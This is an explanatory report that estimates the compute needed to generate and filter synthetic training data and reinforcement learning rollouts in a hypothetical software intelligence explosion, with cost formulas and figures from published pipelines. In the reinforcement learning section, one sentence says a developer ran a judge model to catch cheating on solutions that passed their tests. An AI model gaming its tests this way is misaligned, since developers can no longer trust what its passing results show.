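# How much compute AI-generated training data would take in a software intelligence explosion

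## Why data generation competes for compute when hardware is fixed

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems that do AI research make software progress faster and faster, while the stock of computer chips grows little. Software progress means getting the same capability from less training compute, through better algorithms or better data. ("Compute" means computing power, and also the amount of calculation a job takes.) AI models learn from data, and in this scenario AI systems would have to produce much of that data themselves, on chips that could otherwise train new models or test research ideas. It is unclear how much compute this would take, and whether using it this way would slow or stop the explosion.

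### Training, inference and synthetic data

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together predict what comes next in a text. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The computer makes a forward pass, which runs the model over some text to get predictions, and then a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the model produces new text one token at a time, with a forward pass for each.

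Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. In its guidelines for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) approximates the training compute of a common type of language model as six FLOP per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters that trains on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

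For years most of those tokens came from the internet. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. Developers have responded with synthetic data, which is produced by a program, now usually another model. Some of it is existing text rewritten by a model, such as a web page turned into a tutorial, and some consists of worked solutions. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) mentions distilling such data from stronger models to train weaker ones. The AI news site Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, describes developers having a model write many maths problems and keeping only those whose answers are verified as correct.

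A model can also write exercises without answers, which then need an automatic grader. The standard cases given in *Golden Goose* (2026) are maths problems whose answers a program can verify and coding problems with tests that a computer can run. Recent work described in *ReSyn* (2026) builds whole environments in which written rules determine whether an attempt has succeeded.

Tasks like these feed reinforcement learning. A model attempts the task, the grader scores the attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Each attempt is called a rollout. Rollouts are generated data, and producing their text uses inference compute, but they are easy to overlook because a training run often produces them and uses them up within minutes. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) counts stored collections of scored rollouts as synthetic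 reasoning data.

The boundary between training and data generation is partly a matter of definition. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's "cumulative" training compute. The European Commission's guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data and failed experiments in data generation, but they include rejected samples, so a developer who generates 100 non-public samples and trains on the best 10 must report the compute for all 100. This broad definition suits regulators because they want one number for a finished model. To see what generation displaces, however, the two must be counted separately. Here, generation compute means compute spent running models to produce, check and filter data that models then train on, and training compute means only the compute spent updating weights.

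### Why the argument holds hardware fixed

Chan and colleagues describe the explosion as a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the enlarged workforce produces better AI systems. The first half of this loop is already under way. They cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that AI systems, with only high-level human supervision, did 1% of its research and development work in March 2026 and 26% by August.

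Chips could improve through a similar loop, but more slowly. A developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. If years of progress were compressed into months, that would have to happen first in software.

Holding hardware constant also isolates the question of whether the software feedback loop can sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI systems being enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In the simplest models, progress accelerates when r, the returns to software research, is above 1.

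The stock of AI chips is expected to keep growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume constant compute and call the assumption conservative. But a tripling is small beside the software gains they consider. They give odds of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and they equate three years of progress with a thousandfold rise in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency). Hardware growth could not easily speed up to match. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a faster buildout would require dramatic economic changes.

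A company whose compute triples in a year can triple its output of synthetic data along with everything else it does. If its stock of chips is fixed, any extra compute for generating data has to come from its other work.

### The compute budget

The popular picture of an AI company's compute has two parts, training and inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, object that the run which produces a named model is only the last step of a long exploration. Before it, companies pay for experiments at various scales, for synthetic data, and for models they never release. A fuller breakdown comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean divides a leading company's compute among six uses and guesses that data generation takes roughly a fifth. With slightly different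 boundaries, his six uses give a budget identity:

total compute = training + data generation + experiments + running the AI researchers + serving customers + monitoring

| Use | What the chips do |
|---|---|
| Training | Update the weights of models |
| Data generation | Run models to produce, check and filter training data, rollouts included |
| Experiments | Carry out trial runs that test research ideas |
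| Running the AI researchers | Run the AI systems that write code, plan experiments and interpret results |
| Serving customers | Run models for outside users |
| Monitoring | Run models that check what other models receive and produce |

Dean counts reinforcement learning under training runs, as company accounts tend to, while the identity above counts its rollouts as data generation. Published shares for "synthetic data" will therefore often be lower than the share for data generation as defined here.

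It is safest to read every term as chip time, because inference usually does less arithmetic per chip per second than training. Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning for that reason. A chip that spends most of an hour waiting on memory is still unavailable for other work during that hour. The identity also simplifies by treating chips as interchangeable, since training and inference make different demands on hardware.

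When total compute is fixed, each extra chip-hour used to generate data leaves one less for something else, unless some chips were idle. If a company doubles generation from 20 to 40 of its 100 units of compute, the amount left for its other five uses falls from 80 units to 60, an average cut of a quarter.

The harm depends on what the 20 units are taken from. Taking them from customers costs revenue, which a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might accept for a while. Taking them from experiments could directly slow research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats AI research as the product of two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. If neither can substitute for the other, a company with millions of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas would be stuck, and generating data would use the scarcer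 input.

Better software does not remove the trade-off between generating data and other uses of compute. As models become more efficient, each chip-hour yields more tokens, so a company could generate far more data on the same hardware. But the same gains can also make each chip-hour of training or AI research more productive, in which case a chip-hour spent on data displaces more valuable work than before.

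Formal models of the explosion tend to leave out the link between inference compute and training data. In the version of their model that allows for bottlenecks, Cunningham and colleagues treat inference compute as an input to better algorithms and data as a separate input to AI capabilities, even though generating data takes inference compute. Davidson and Houlden count data as part of software, but say they do not model how AI systems improve software, whether by generating synthetic data or by designing new algorithms. Their research inputs are cognitive labour and compute for experiments, and they do not separately count the compute used to generate data.

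### How much data, at what cost, instead of what

People who ask whether data will "bottleneck" an intelligence explosion may be asking how much data a developer must make, how much compute each useful token takes, or what else the developer could have done with that compute. Rough arithmetic shows that one of these can be large while another is small.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. Two of the models that the European Commission uses to illustrate its formula were each trained on 36 trillion tokens. If a company wanted to generate that much new text and kept one token in ten, as in the Commission's example of discarded samples, it would have to generate 360 trillion tokens, which would take all of OpenAI's estimated capacity for 36 days. The same capacity could instead run the equivalent of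 20 million AI researchers, assuming about 500,000 tokens for one researcher's working day, a figure Chan and colleagues take from a benchmark of AI research tasks. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and the compute needed per token varies greatly with model size, so these figures are meaningful only as orders of magnitude.

The burden of generating data depends on how much data the company needs, how much compute each useful token takes, and what that compute would otherwise be used for. If the company needs only a hundredth as much data, the job takes under nine hours and hardly matters. But if each useful token also takes a hundred times the compute, because the generator has to think at length and most attempts fail, the job is back to 36 days. If that capacity would otherwise have served customers, the 20 million researchers keep working and the company loses revenue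 instead.

### Two opposed starting points

Both main positions on the compute used to generate data appear in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

One argument is that forecasts of an explosion extrapolate past software progress, which means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data. On this argument, the explosion does not depend on a growing quantity of data, so generating data can continue to take a small share of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found most algorithmic progress to be "data-augmenting", meaning that better algorithms substitute for more data. They also cite researchers who expect a shortage of high-quality data to hold capabilities back.

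The opposite position starts from where good data comes from. Today developers can filter human writing, pay experts for demonstrations, or build tasks out of software that people have already written. Once AI systems are better than the best humans there is no such stock to draw on. They would have to construct demonstrations and tasks better than any in existence, and Forethought expects this to take long stretches of thinking on scarce compute. (Some sceptics have a different worry. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data will slow an explosion. On the sceptics' account, much of what AI research requires is tacit knowledge, or depends on studies nobody has run yet. Compute spent on generation would not supply that.)

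These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns the number of tokens and the second concerns the compute used to produce each one. The first is also weaker than it seems, because a developer in an explosion would want a more capable model, and needing less data to reach the same capability is little evidence of how much data a more capable model needs. With training compute fixed, the developer would naturally use an efficiency gain to train a better model in a run of the same size. That suggests roughly flat demand for tokens, some of which the developer can reuse from one model to the next. The compute needed to generate data then depends mostly on how many tokens have to be new, and on whether the compute behind each useful token rises faster than better software reduces it.

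## What it costs to generate and filter training data

The compute needed for each useful token depends on how a developer makes it. In most synthetic data pipelines, a model (the generator) writes data from a prompt or a source text, a program or another model checks the result, filters remove whatever is bad or repetitive, and a model (the student) trains on the rest. The generator and the student can be the same model.

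### The steps of a pipeline

A model given the same prompt thousands of times tends to give similar answers, so the first step is to vary the prompts. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) created practice conversations by giving the generator a randomly chosen persona each time. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the company Pleias and several universities generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into passages and used each one about a hundred times, varying the type of question, its difficulty, the language and the imagined reader.

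Collecting source text takes little compute, but the generator has to read it, and reading a token takes a forward pass, just as writing one does. Banerjee and colleagues' generator read 273 million tokens of instructions and earlier conversation to write 24 million. Reading takes less time per token than writing, though, because a chip can process many input tokens at once.

Some developers filter before they generate. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, used a model with 70 billion parameters to rewrite Python programs from a public collection. They first dropped programs that failed to compile, then those that scored badly on an automatic style checker. Neither filter needs an AI model, and together they reduced 41 million programs to 24 million, which cut the rewriting work by about 40%.

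The compute needed to generate each token depends on the size of the generator. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these active parameters count towards the compute.

Checking generated data can take almost no compute or more than everything else combined. Automatic checks of maths answers and code can run on ordinary processors, which leaves the AI chips free. Having a model read and grade the output takes more compute. Fujii and colleagues had their 70-billion-parameter model score each program from 0 to 10. Scoring took 19,477 H100-hours (hours on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip), compared with 23,703 for rewriting the programs. It improved results on two coding benchmarks by less than a point, so they left it out.

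Banerjee and colleagues spent far more on judging their training data than on generating it. Their generator model had 8 billion parameters and their judge model had 32 billion. For each conversation, the judge compared two candidate replies and voted 32 times, with the order of the replies shuffled, so that random errors would cancel. In the dataset they built to train helpfulness, the generator produced 24 million tokens and the judge produced 1,313 million, or nearly 400 per vote. At commercial prices, generation cost $15.56 and judging $1,052.67. Counting both input and output tokens, the judge did about 30 times as much arithmetic as the generator. The bill would have been about twice as high if filters had not removed half the conversations before judging.

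Most filtering and deduplication takes little compute. Banerjee and colleagues discarded conversations of unusual length and any that contained a five-word sequence found in more than 5% of the collection. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked rewritten web pages with a small text classifier and kept the top 10%. Generating the text that gets rejected takes far more compute. Nguyen and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model rewrite every page in their pool, so the model wrote about ten tokens for each one they kept.

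The student then trains on whatever survives, once or several times.

### The cost ratio

A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. A backward pass takes about twice as much, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the figure used in the European Commission's formula. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a university lecture by an Nvidia researcher, uses these two figures to calculate the total compute for training a model and generating its synthetic data. With a few more terms for waste and repetition, the same figures also give the ratio of generation compute to training compute.

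Let the generator have Nt active parameters, the checking model Nv and the student Ns. For each token that reaches the training set, the generator writes k tokens. If the checker reads each of them once, writing and checking together take 2k(Nt + Nv) FLOP. If the student makes e passes over the data, it spends 6Ns × e FLOP on that token. So:

generation / training = 2k(Nt + Nv) / (6 Ns e)

The acceptance rate, the fraction of generated tokens that are used for training, is 1/k. If a program does the checking, Nv is zero. If a judge model votes 32 times, its compute is counted 32 times, and any reasoning it writes takes additional compute.

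This ratio is in FLOP. The ratio in chip-hours equals the ratio in FLOP multiplied by training utilization and divided by generation utilization, where utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. Utilization is usually lower for generation than for training.

Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15–35% for pre-training, the long first phase of learning from a very large body of text. For reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, they assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Round figures of 30% for training and 10% for generation fit within these ranges. At those rates, each FLOP of generation takes three times as many chip-hours as a FLOP of training.

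When a model trains on its own output, with no checking model and one pass over the data, Nt and Ns are equal and cancel out, so the ratio is k/3 in FLOP. If the developer keeps everything, k is 1 and the ratio is 1/3 in FLOP. In hardware time it is 1, so generating the data takes as long as training on it. If the developer keeps one token in 16, the ratio is 5.3 in FLOP and 16 in hardware time, and generation takes 94% of the combined chip-hours. At these utilizations, the hardware ratio for a model that trains on its own output is k divided by e.

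### Hidden reasoning, repetition and reuse

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If the developer keeps only the answer, every reasoning token raises k. A generator that writes nine hidden tokens for each visible one has a k of 10 before any filtering. Keeping only one answer in 16 then raises k to 160. Nguyen and colleagues' model reasoned about the purpose of each web page before rewriting it, so their k was higher than the 10 that filtering alone implies. Developers can also keep the reasoning as training data. SYNTH includes the generator's reasoning, compressed into a shorthand of symbols, and the student learns from it.

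Because k is measured in tokens rather than attempts, it also depends on the length of failed attempts. If a generator solves one problem in 16 but writes twice as much when it fails, k is 31 rather than 16.

Repeating data reduces how much has to be generated. A student that makes four passes over the same data needs a quarter as much of it for a run of the same length. But Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which returns diminished after about four passes, and Tramel puts the limit nearer two for mixtures of experts. He also reports that the team behind the Chinese model Kimi K2 found ten different rephrasings, each used once, worked at least as well as one rephrasing used ten times. Ten rephrasings take ten times as much generation for the same amount of training.

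The formula also assumes that the student trains only on generated text. If only part of the training text is synthetic, the ratio for the whole run shrinks in proportion. Tramel works out an example using Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia dataset in which 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. He assumes a generator with 12 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion, and finds that generation takes about 15% as much arithmetic as training. If training ran at 30% utilization and generation at 10%, generation would take about 45% as much chip time as training.

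When several students train on the same dataset, the denominator is the sum of their training compute. With ten students of equal size, each one's share is a tenth of the compute used to produce the data. An AI company trains many models, including small versions of its main model and trial runs, so its data may take less compute per student than the one-student formula suggests. This saving lasts only as long as the data stays useful, and a stronger model may learn little from exercises that were hard for its predecessor.

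The table below gives the ratio for several cases, assuming 30% utilization for training and 10% for generation. The generator and student are the same size except in the last row.

| Case | k | Ratio in FLOP | Ratio in hardware time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept, one pass | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| One token in 16 kept | 16 | 5.3 | 16 |
| One in 16 kept, checker as large as the generator | 16 | 10.7 | 32 |
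| One in 16 kept, four passes | 16 | 1.3 | 4 |
| One in 16 kept, nine hidden tokens per visible token | 160 | 53 | 160 |
| Everything kept, generator a tenth of the student's size | 1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The 32 in the third row is probably too high, because a checker that only reads text uses its hardware more fully than a generator that writes it. Even so, the hardware ratios in the table range over a factor of 1,600, and every row describes something a developer might plausibly do.

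### Testing the formula on published pipelines

The training half of the formula is easy to confirm and more predictable than the generation half. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters took 6,300 GPU-hours to train on 500 billion tokens, using Nvidia chips similar to the H100 that each ran at about 415 trillion FLOP per second. (GPUs are the type of chip that most AI companies use.) At that speed, 6 FLOP per parameter per token comes to about 6,000 GPU-hours.

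SYNTH offers the best test because it reports chip time for both generation and training. Its generators were mostly fine-tuned versions of a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and producing the final corpus took 6,145 H100-hours. A student with about 600 million parameters then trained for 843 H100-hours on 158 billion tokens, or about two passes over the corpus. With k at 1, the formula gives a generation-to-training ratio of 3.4 in FLOP, which the threefold correction raises to about 10 in hardware time. The actual ratio was 7.3, which is reasonably close for a simple formula that ignores the generators' input tokens.

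Generation took most of the compute in this case, mainly because the generator was 20 times the size of the student. The developers trained four models on the corpus and divided the compute used to produce it equally among them. Each model's share is 1,536 hours, which lowers the ratio for the 600-million-parameter student to 1.8.

The formula does worse on FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model with 1.7 billion parameters produced it by turning web pages into tutorials, tables, maths problems and lists of questions and answers. This took about 14,700 H100-hours. Suppose that a student with 3 billion parameters, like the one in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, made one pass over this text. The formula gives a ratio of 0.19 in FLOP and, with the threefold correction,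 0.57 in hardware time. At the training speed reported in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the student would need about 6,100 hours, so the real ratio would be 2.4, about four times the prediction.

The error comes from utilization. Each chip generated about 9,200 tokens per second, which for such a small model is only 3% of an H100's peak, while the training run reached about 42%. The correction should therefore have been about thirteenfold, not threefold.

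Nguyen and colleagues' method, ReWire, takes much more compute. In their largest experiment, a 70-billion-parameter generator rewrote a pool of 345 billion tokens. They kept the best tenth, mixed it with an equal amount of good web text, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on two passes over the mixture. By the formula, generation took about 17 times as many FLOP as training on the synthetic half of the mixture, and about 8 times as many as the whole training run. Both figures leave out the generator's hidden reasoning.

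The ratio in chip time was higher still. *RePro* (2025), which presents a rewriting method that uses less compute, puts ReWire at 63,360 H100-hours for a pool of 72 billion tokens. At that rate, the larger pool would take about 300,000 H100-hours. Training the student would take around 4,000 at the speed reported in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, so generation would take nearly 80 times as much chip time as training. That is too much compute for a single small model, but it might be reasonable for a dataset that many larger models will share.

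The table below compares the chip time these projects spent generating text. The utilization figures assume that each token takes 2 FLOP per generator parameter and that outputs are about as long as inputs for *RePro* and ReWire.

| Pipeline | Generator parameters | Tokens | H100-hours | Hours per billion tokens | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePro, small generator | 1 billion | 72 billion | 698 | 10 | 6% |
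| RePro, larger generator | 4 billion | 72 billion | 1,536 | 21 | 11% |
| FinePhrase | 1.7 billion | 486 billion | 14,700 | 30 | 3% |
| SYNTH | 12 billion | 80 billion | 6,145 | 77 | 9% |
| ReWire | 70 billion | 72 billion | 63,360 | 880 | 4% |

Published figures for the same dataset sometimes differ. Niklaus and colleagues list SYNTH at 4,000 hours, while its developers' accounts show 6,145. They also list ReWire at about 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens, which is exactly the rate given in *RePro*, so the two figures probably come from the same measurement.

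The implied utilization runs from 3% to 11%. These figures are somewhat too low because they leave out the source text each generator read and, for ReWire, the hidden reasoning. Still, they suggest that the 10% in the worked example is optimistic for pipelines like these. With training utilization at 30–40%, the correction from FLOP to chip time is a factor of about 3 to 13, which would raise Tramel's 15% for Nemotron-CC to between about 45% and nearly 200%.

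Tramel concludes that generation is cheap, which is reasonable in dollar terms. He estimates $46–87 per billion tokens for a 12-billion-parameter generator on an H100, and $14–35 for one with 3 billion. The measured pipelines cost more. At his rental price of $2.50–3.00 an hour, SYNTH's 77 hours per billion tokens come to about $190–230. FinePhrase comes to about $75–90, although its generator is smaller than either of his. His estimates assume a low-precision number format that speeds up the chips, which may explain part of the gap. Tramel also expects the cost to fall about tenfold with each new generation of GPUs, but a company with a fixed stock of chips could not count on that.

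Better software and model choices have already saved a lot of compute. Cosmopedia, an open dataset from 2024, took more than 10,000 H100-hours to generate 25 billion tokens. FinePhrase produced about 13 times as many tokens per GPU-hour by using a much smaller generator and speculative decoding, which predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together.

### Costs outside the formula

The formula leaves out the compute used to prepare a generator. *RePro* first trained its generators to rewrite pages faithfully, which added 29 hours for the small generator and 192 for the larger one, or 4% and 11% of the total. SYNTH's developers fine-tuned their generators on 133 million tokens from Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their GPU-hours do not include this. The omission is probably minor, because the final corpus was 600 times the size of Gemini's contribution. Even if each Gemini token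 took 50 times as much compute as a token in the corpus, including them would add only about 8%.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes a pipeline with much more preparation. It keeps retraining the generator while the student learns. One model scores the quality of the generator's output, and another check tests whether the output is faithful to the source. A third check estimates how much the text would teach the student, which takes two forward passes per sample. Data generation, including training the generator, took 26.7% of all H100-hours for a student with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. The generators were about as large as the bigger student, or larger, but these shares were still modest, partly because the students trained on the same small collection several times.

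Trial and error can take more compute than generating the final dataset. SYNTH took 10,804 GPU-hours of generation in total, and more than 40% of that went into versions that are not in the final corpus. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens, about twice as many as FinePhrase contains, while comparing prompts, generators and source texts. A company might record such work under experiments instead of data generation, but it uses the same chips.

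The students in these projects are all far smaller than the models that leading companies train, so generation takes more compute relative to training than it would for a large student trained on the same data. Training a student with about 7.5 billion parameters on one pass over FinePhrase would take as many chip-hours as writing the dataset did. For a student with 100 billion active parameters, writing would take only about 8% as many chip-hours as training. That figure depends on using a small generator, which can be enough for rewriting human-written text. If only the developer's best model can produce the data, the generator is about as large as the student, and generation no longer takes less compute relative to training as the student grows.

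## Reinforcement learning, where models train on their own output

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Those attempts change as the model improves, so the developer has to keep generating new data for as long as the model trains. When a model rewrites web pages to make training data, by contrast, the developer can generate the text once and train on it months later. Companies usually record the whole reinforcement learning process as training, even though most of the chips involved may be running inference.

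### One step of reinforcement learning

*INTELLECT-2*, by Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues at the company Prime Intellect (2025), describes a typical step. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on chips that outside contributors connected over the internet. At each step, the generating machines made 16 attempts at each of 256 maths and coding tasks, for a total of 4,096 rollouts. A program checked the maths answers and ran the code against tests, then scored each correct attempt 1 and each incorrect one 0.

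To learn from these scores, the usual method compares each attempt with the others at the same task. An attempt's "advantage" is how far its score is above or below the group's average:

advantage = score − average score of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. The training machines then adjust the weights to make every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely. (Jaghouar and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty from the score when an attempt missed a target length.)

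Finally, the training machines send the new weights back to the generating machines. For INTELLECT-2, this transfer was 62 gigabytes over the internet and took 14 minutes on average. Meanwhile, the generating machines kept generating rollouts with weights that were two or more steps old, which is called asynchronous reinforcement learning. In a synchronous system, generation stops until the new weights are ready.

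Under this report's definition, only the weight updates in this loop count as training compute. But generation and updating run as a single job, and a company that runs it on 1,000 chips has little reason to report how many were used to generate text.

### How much of the work is generation

Writing a token takes a third as many FLOP as training on it, so a run that trained on every rollout exactly once would use a quarter of its FLOP on generation. Jaghouar and colleagues report a much larger share, with about 4.5 times as many FLOP going to inference as to training. To reach that ratio, their system would have had to write 13 or 14 tokens for each one it trained on. It did discard many rollouts, but that would be a lot of waste, and the reported ratio may partly reflect the capacity of the contributed chips instead of the arithmetic they performed.

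Developers more often report how many chips they assign to each job. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives figures for two open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's next model, trained on a conventional cluster. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The AI company Reflection did the largest of these runs. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes about four weeks of reinforcement learning that produced more than 100 million rollouts.

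| Source | Parameters | Chip type | Generating rollouts | Updating weights | Share generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, smaller model | 7 billion | H100 | 7 servers | 2 servers | 78% |
| *Olmo 3*, larger model | 32 billion | H100 | 20 servers | 8 servers | 71% |
| Senghaas and colleagues | 106 billion (12 billion active) | H200 | 352 chips | 128 chips | 73% |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion | GB200 | 64 chips | 16 chips | 80% |
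| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 501 billion (23 billion active) | GB300 | up to 8,576 chips | up to 1,920 chips | 80–84% |

Generation takes between 71% and 84% of the chips for every model, even though the models differ in size by a factor of about 70. If there were four generating chips for each training chip and every rollout were used once, each training chip would do 12 times as much arithmetic per second as each generating chip. That is near the top of the 3-to-13 range implied by the pipelines that rewrite text. Discarded rollouts probably explain part of this 12-fold difference.

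Chips assigned to a job may also sit idle. The training chips in the Olmo 3 runs spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. The developers count only the time these chips were busy, and estimate that inference took about 14 times as much compute as training for the smaller model and 5 times as much for the larger one. (The calculation used for the smaller model would give 10 for the larger one.) For a compute budget, the number of assigned chips is the better measure because it includes idle chips.

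In some systems, the same chips alternate between writing rollouts and updating weights, an arrangement that *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) compares with using separate groups of chips. The split can then be measured in time. *DORA* (2026) puts rollouts at 50–80% of each step, and *ReFlow* (2026) cites around 80% of total training time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports higher shares for models allowed to write up to 16,000 tokens per attempt: 84% for a coding model and 91% for a maths model. At limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share was above 95%.

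The shares of time spent on generation and updating are less informative for systems in which the two overlap. In a representative Olmo 3 run, generation continued throughout each 1,000-second step, and updating the weights took 125 of those seconds.

### What changes the split

Long rollouts increase the share of compute used for generation, partly because they finish at different times. A model writes each token after the one before it, so extra chips do little to speed up a single long rollout. In a synchronous system, chips that finish early wait for the longest rollout in the batch. The larger Olmo 3 model was allowed about 32,000 tokens per rollout but used 14,628 on average. Making every chip wait would have wasted up to 54% of the generation compute.

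Better engineering can recover much of this time. A system can start a new rollout whenever one finishes and load new weights while rollouts are still in progress. Loading weights mid-rollout made generation in the Olmo 3 runs up to four times as fast. In Senghaas and colleagues' runs, a step took about 1,500 seconds with this method and more than twice as long without it.

Agents make the problem harder because their tasks vary widely in length. Reflection's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about 2% of rollouts took more than an hour. In about a fifth of training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours.

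Many rollouts also teach the model nothing. If all 16 attempts at a task succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance of this is:

chance of a wasted group = p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

When reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task, a group of attempts provides no training signal if they all succeed or all fail. With 16 attempts per group, the chance of this is negligible for a task that the model solves half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 85%, so the developer needs about seven groups to get a useful one. At 0.1%, it takes 63 groups, or about 1,000 attempts. The same numbers apply to tasks that the model solves 99% or 99.9% of the time. A developer therefore needs tasks near the limit of the model's ability, and that limit moves as the model learns.

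Jaghouar and colleagues' system keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results. They call the extra inference convenient because it gave their contributors' machines more to do. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert some of them from other work to run it.

Developers can also remove unsuitable tasks in advance. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a smaller model on an unfiltered set of maths problems, its scores barely improved. Its scores improved significantly once the team kept only the problems the model had solved between one and four times in eight attempts. But this filtering also requires rollouts. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids groups by making only one attempt at each task.

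Tools and environments add another kind of delay, because an agent that repairs software, for example, has to wait for commands and tests to run. Most of that work can run on ordinary processors. Senghaas and colleagues kept more than 4,000 isolated environments open at once for their coding tasks, and Reflection spread its environments across more than 20 clusters. But a paused rollout can take up memory on the AI chips.

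The model also has to process what the tools return. It can reuse stored results from earlier in a conversation, but after a weight update, Reflection's system recomputes the whole conversation at the agent's next turn. For much of the run, the model processed more new or recomputed input tokens than it generated, even though stored results covered more than 94% of its input. Reflection also ran a separate judge model on software solutions that had passed their tests, to catch cheating. Processing input and judging solutions both use inference compute without producing tokens for the model to train on.

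Rollouts can also become stale, meaning the model has changed so much since they began that it would no longer attempt the task the same way. Some staleness is harmless. In a test on a small model, Jaghouar and colleagues found no loss when rollouts were up to four steps old, and Khatri and colleagues got their best results by letting training run up to eight steps ahead. Senghaas and colleagues discarded any rollout that spanned more than eight versions of the model.

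A stricter limit wastes more rollouts or leaves more chips idle. It could also bias the data, since the longest rollouts, which *DORA* describes as the most valuable, are the most likely to exceed it. Reflection reduced this problem by giving different kinds of tasks different deadlines, but its system still discarded rollouts that ran over.

### How little one score teaches

All this generation yields very few scores. A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when success and failure are equally likely. For a task that the model solves 1% of the time, a score carries 0.08 bits on average. The developer gets at most one bit from an average Olmo 3 rollout, which takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate with the 32-billion-parameter model and three times as much to train on. Pre-training on ordinary text, by contrast, provides a training signal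 at every token.

The score also doesn't indicate which tokens mattered. If a proof fails because of one bad step, the update makes the good steps less likely too. These errors tend to cancel out, but only over many rollouts.

A model can learn more from each rollout if an expert model teaches it. Reflection trained two expert models with reinforcement learning and then used them to teach a third. The third model wrote the rollouts, and at each token, training compared its probabilities for every possible next token with those of one of the experts. This gives far more feedback than a single score, but it requires an expert that already has the skill, so it cannot replace the slower search for skills that no model has yet.

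One bit of information about whether a difficult program works may also be more useful than many bits about how people phrase things. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, the later phase that includes reinforcement learning. From around September 2024, new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Each extra FLOP of post-training was therefore roughly 100 times as useful, despite the scarcity of scores. Part of that advantage came from post-training starting small, so it shrinks as post-training grows. Khatri and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning level off when the model and the set of tasks stay the same. Their longest run was approaching a ceiling of about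 65% on maths problems held back for testing.

The main argument for using so much compute is that the data can become better than anything people have written. A model that imitates human solutions mostly learns to match them, but reinforcement learning needs only a grader that can recognise a better solution. If one attempt in 16 produces a better solution, training makes similar attempts more common, and the next round of search starts from the improved model.

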